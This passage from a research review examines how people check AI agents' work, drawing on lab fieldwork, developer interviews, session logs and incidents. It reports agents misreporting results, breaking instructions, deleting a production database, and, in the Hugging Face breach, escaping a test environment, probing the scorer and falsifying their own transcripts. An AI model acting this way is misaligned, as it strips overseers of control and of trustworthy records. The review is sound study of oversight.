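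The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Park and Choi describe a 2025 study called EvilGenie, in which a language model was highly effective at spotting agents that cheated on coding tasks, and adding hidden tests helped little. They also cite a 2026 study by Advani, in which no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably detected false claims of success by agents that used apps and databases. Cheating in code often leaves signs in the code itself, which may explain the difference.

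Sun and colleagues give an example of a problem that a busy person could easily miss. A coding agent compared several versions of a classifier and chose the one that classified 90 of 120 validation examples correctly, compared with 86 for the original. Validation examples are set aside to measure accuracy, so a model shouldn't train on them. The chosen version had trained on 80 additional examples, 8 of which were slightly altered copies of validation examples. The agent delivered this version and reported an improvement of 3.3 percentage points.

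In a second run, software prompted the agent to review its evidence before reporting. The agent traced where the additional examples came from, disclosed the overlap, and kept the original classifier. The files already contained everything it needed, but to find the overlap, a person would have had to trace the origin of 80 examples behind a modest and plausible gain. The researchers ran this case only once with the review and once without, and didn't ask people to look for the error, so it shows what rereading can find but not how often it succeeds.

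## Field studies and incidents: how deployed agents are checked

People who use agents at work usually don't know the right answer in advance, unlike researchers who test agents and monitors on tasks they chose and already know the answers to. These users also have to fit checking around the rest of their job. Observers have studied how they check agents' work by spending time in a laboratory, interviewing programmers and collecting logs of real coding sessions. Incidents add cases in which an agent did damage that somebody eventually discovered.

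### Three practices in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The lab's biologists and computer scientists gave ordinary research tasks to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then judged whether a scientist would accept how the agents did them. The team was testing the agents, not relying on them for live research, so it had more reason than most users to look for faults. Passi and Singh use its work to illustrate three practices: auditing a run afterwards, monitoring it while it happens, and steering the agent beforehand.

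The case for auditing comes from a fruit fly task in which an agent's result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to work out each fly's average speed first and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the accepted margin of error, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the team went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used data from one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speed was close to the average by chance.

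In an invented example, four flies move at 6, 9, 12 and 13 millimetres per second, and the benchmark accepts any answer within 1.5 of the true average, which is 10. An agent that takes the shortcut of reporting one fly's speed as the average passes only if it picks the second fly. If its choice has nothing to do with speed, it passes one such recording a quarter of the time, and all of three similar recordings less than 2% of the time. Repeating the task on new data can therefore expose a bad method even if nobody reads the trace, as long as someone knows the right answers for the new data.

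Without those answers, an auditor has to reconstruct what the agent did, which takes a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer it. Outsiders may not have such records at all. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

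Passi and Singh describe a monitoring check that Ryo, the project's lead researcher, showed them. The agent's task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air at each moment of its walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of the two front legs should show one moving forward as the other moves back. If the plot doesn't show this, something went wrong before the labelling began. The check takes a few seconds and relies on how flies walk, not on the agent's description of its work.

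The plot would still look normal if every label were off by one frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If a leg lifts or lands every ten frames, a one-frame shift mislabels a tenth of the frames. Catching this requires separately checking that the two files line up.

The episode is weaker evidence about watching an agent live, because Ryo was showing a check that someone could make between two stages of an analysis, and the team did not observe its agents continuously. The episode suggests what could be useful in a monitoring display, but not whether people would keep looking at it.

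Steering raised the question of how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent only to assemble what the scientists had already worked out. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt, which cost more to run.

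An instruction to average each fly separately might have prevented the shortcut, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it. Writing down every such rule also takes much of the time that delegation was supposed to save. The debate also matters to anyone who relies on published success rates. A rate measured with an expert's detailed instructions may be a poor predictor of how the agent will do for a scientist who types two lines, because the prompt is part of what defines the reference class.

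### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers have used agents in their daily work for longer than people in most other professions. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits for their agents in advance, planned the work with them, and reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched an agent at work, and most never chose to read its reasoning as it appeared.

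One likely reason is that they had divided their projects into small tasks that agents finished quickly and that they could test separately. When they did notice trouble during a run, the sign was often indirect, such as the agent taking unusually long. Some found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished code, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that they used to get through it.

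| Shortcut | Why developers use it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | A plan is much quicker to read than code | Departures from the plan |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Test results are easier to review than code | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Skimming the code, the agent's reasons and its summaries | There is too much to read | Faults that look normal at a glance |
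| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | They don't know enough to judge | Faults that only an expert would recognize |

Developers gave two main reasons why full review is slow. They understand code less well when they haven't written it, and one compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. They also have to review the code again each time the agent fixes something, because it may have changed other parts too.

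Tests appealed to the developers because a failure shows where to look and a pass seems to make looking unnecessary. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designers wanted. This is true, but tests that complete are very hard to write, because someone would have to think of every requirement, including those so obvious that nobody writes them down.

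Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, not as laziness. That is a fair explanation of why people take them, but it doesn't justify the resulting beliefs. Interviews also can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through.

The same developers could be much stricter when the stakes were high. One who worked on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." He expected colleagues to ask him in meetings exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that was only needed for a demonstration. In interviews with other software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), oversight similarly varied with risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. Several people skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because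 there was too much. One had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, though nobody measured whether such caution lasts.

### What users object to in real sessions

Logs record what people typed, which may be less careful than the habits they describe. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, then a second pass to discard claims that the conversation didn't support. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

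The table shows what the developers objected to. Some used the agent in a code editor, and others used it from a command line. An episode can belong to more than one category.

| The agent | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
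| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Ran a command wrongly | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Faulty code ranks only fourth. Developers can often notice the three kinds of error above it without reading any code. A developer who told an agent not to touch a file can see whether it did, and one who is told that a button now works can click it. Tang and colleagues expect their data to cover broken instructions more completely than small coding errors, which developers often fix without mentioning. The data would also miss subtle faults that nobody noticed, because no developer would have objected to them.

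Objections are a poor measure of how often agents go wrong, because people object only to the errors they notice. Suppose one team's agent makes 100 errors and the team notices 20% of them, while another team's agent makes 40 and the team notices 75%. The first team objects 20 times and the second 30 times, although the second has the better agent. In the real sessions, developers objected less often per message from the command line (0.051 episodes) than in an editor (0.132). The command-line agents may have made fewer errors, or the developers may have seen less of the code. Tang and colleagues also point out that the two groups used different agents for different work.

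Tang and colleagues could tell how the episode ended for only 9% of their cases. In 91% of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. These figures leave out errors that the agent found and repaired before anyone noticed, because an episode entered the data only if a developer had complained. Agents may therefore find their own mistakes more often than the 3% suggests.

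Most of the recorded episodes wasted developers' time and reduced their trust but did not damage their systems. Only 11 of the 16,118 involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent deleting uncommitted work. The language model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them were about agents violating instructions or misreporting their work.

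After a session with at least one objection, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of containing another, compared with 34% after a session without one. Part of this difference may come from some developers objecting more than others, but it still seems sensible for an overseer to check the next session more carefully after an objection.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from a growing public collection. Tang and colleagues used an earlier release of this collection, so the two studies are not fully independent. In sessions with Claude Code, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification on about 3%. Developers usually caught errors only when they inspected the output themselves.

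Baumann and colleagues also checked for errors without relying on developers' complaints, by running a security scanner on the code before and after each change that developers saved to their projects. Changes introduced 0.47 apparent weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the saved code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Developers objected about as often in both kinds of session, so they were evidently not passive when the agent wrote nearly everything, but their objections didn't keep these weaknesses out. This comparison is the best evidence in these logs of errors that users let through, though it doesn't prove that the agents caused the difference, because the tasks also differed and security scanners raise false alarms.

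### Who noticed, and from what evidence

When the Replit agent deleted a founder's production database, as Wang and colleagues recount, the founder learned of it only after the deletion was complete. The agent itself had reported the deletion. Such an admission is better evidence than a claim of success, because agents often claim success when they have failed but have no obvious reason to invent a failure. The founder could also confirm the deletion by looking at the database. But the admission came too late to prevent the loss, and it couldn't establish that nothing else had changed.

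The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much harder to trace. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found out that Hugging Face had already done so, before OpenAI knew whom its agents had attacked.

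The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting. OpenAI (2026) published a statement about the attack on July 21, ten days after the agents began it. But Redwood Research, a nonprofit that took part in the outside investigation, notes that by OpenAI's account its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. So some of the evidence existed weeks before anyone interpreted it correctly.

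METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much work it took to establish what the agents had done. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

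Investigators could not have safely judged the agents from the transcripts alone. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own records, and METR found small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That figure includes only the alterations investigators could detect. The messages provided a second record, stored separately, but the agents had written those too.

Evidence independent of the agents' own accounts had to come from the computer systems involved. OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to confirm what its models had done in its own and Hugging Face's networks and to other organizations. Hugging Face also published a technical reconstruction, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. It could know what had happened on its own servers without trusting the agents or OpenAI.

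Working out why the agents had done it took longer. Fortune reported in July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass their test. A month later, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hiding the answers better might have been enough to stop agents that were only after the answers, but agents trying to find out how they will be scored may look for that information anywhere.

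The transcripts were too long for METR's investigators to read in full, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". They also say their data missed a small part of the activity. They therefore faced the same problem as an ordinary overseer with a long trace, though they had far more time, money and skill.

OpenAI's own report is not independent confirmation of METR's findings. OpenAI supplied METR's data, set the scope of its work and could remove non-public information from its report, and METR's findings informed OpenAI's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to July 13. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report mentions it. METR also says that its wish to keep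 companies willing to invite outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have recognized the incident as unsafe. METR did not check this claim or the others in the report. The claim may be true, but it is hypothetical and comes from the company that built the safeguards. Someone could test it by running the safeguards on records of the incident, to see whether they flag it, and on records of ordinary work, to see how often they raise false alarms.

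The outside investigation took place because OpenAI invited it. Passi and Singh argue that an organization should not have to rely on a supplier's goodwill like this, and should make access to the relevant records a condition of using an agent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth.

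### What incident collections leave out

Even public incidents are hard to count. Wang and colleagues drew their 695 cases from two public repositories. When they compared 20 incidents from one with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both. Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the two repositories had collected their cases independently, the total number of such incidents would be about

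20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

Together, the two lists contain 30 different incidents, so they would be missing more than 40% of the total. The true gap is probably larger because both repositories rely on public reports. A widely reported incident is likely to be in both and an obscure one in neither, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low.

The estimate also covers only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. People notice a deleted database because it stops a business from working, but they may never notice that an agent gave a family the wrong aquarium price or a laboratory a slightly wrong average. Incident collections therefore contain many errors with dramatic effects but few of the subtle ones that overseers find hardest to catch.

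Company records have a related gap. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) review what different kinds of evidence about agents can support. They accept a developer's own records as evidence that a system exists and that certain failures have occurred, but warn that such records often lack a complete count of the runs from which those failures came. Without that count, readers can't tell whether ten reported failures occurred in a thousand runs or ten million. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the Hugging Face breach, but it shows that such a failure is possible, that warning signs can go unheeded for weeks, and that a transcript can be false.

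### Where knowledge of the work helps

Much of how people check agents at work resembles what participants did in the experiments. Developers who treat a plan as a record of the work judge a run by whether its process looks reasonable, as many participants did with the web agent. They also rely on passing tests and look closely only when something seems wrong.

The clearest difference is that people at work often know what a correct result has to look like. Many participants in the coding experiment made only general checks. Ryo could make a diagnostic check at a glance because he knew before the agent started that the two lines for the fly's legs had to alternate. His team also knew that their field averages the data within each fly first, so they could recognize the shortcut as an error even though the number was acceptable. A developer who has worked on a program for years can ask whether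 a new function is needed at all, which someone new to the program is unlikely to think of.

People at work can also make a task easier to check before they delegate it. The developers in the interviews split their projects into pieces with results they could test, while participants in the experiments had to judge whatever run the researchers gave them. The developers also learn more about whether the code works later, when a colleague uses it or it fails.

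None of the field studies measured how many errors people catch when they know the work. The laboratory's audit found one bad method behind an acceptable answer, but Passi and Singh don't report how many it missed. In the coding sessions, developers missed security weaknesses even though they were working on their own projects. Agents also make it easy for people to take on work they don't know enough about to check. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said that they "looked legit".
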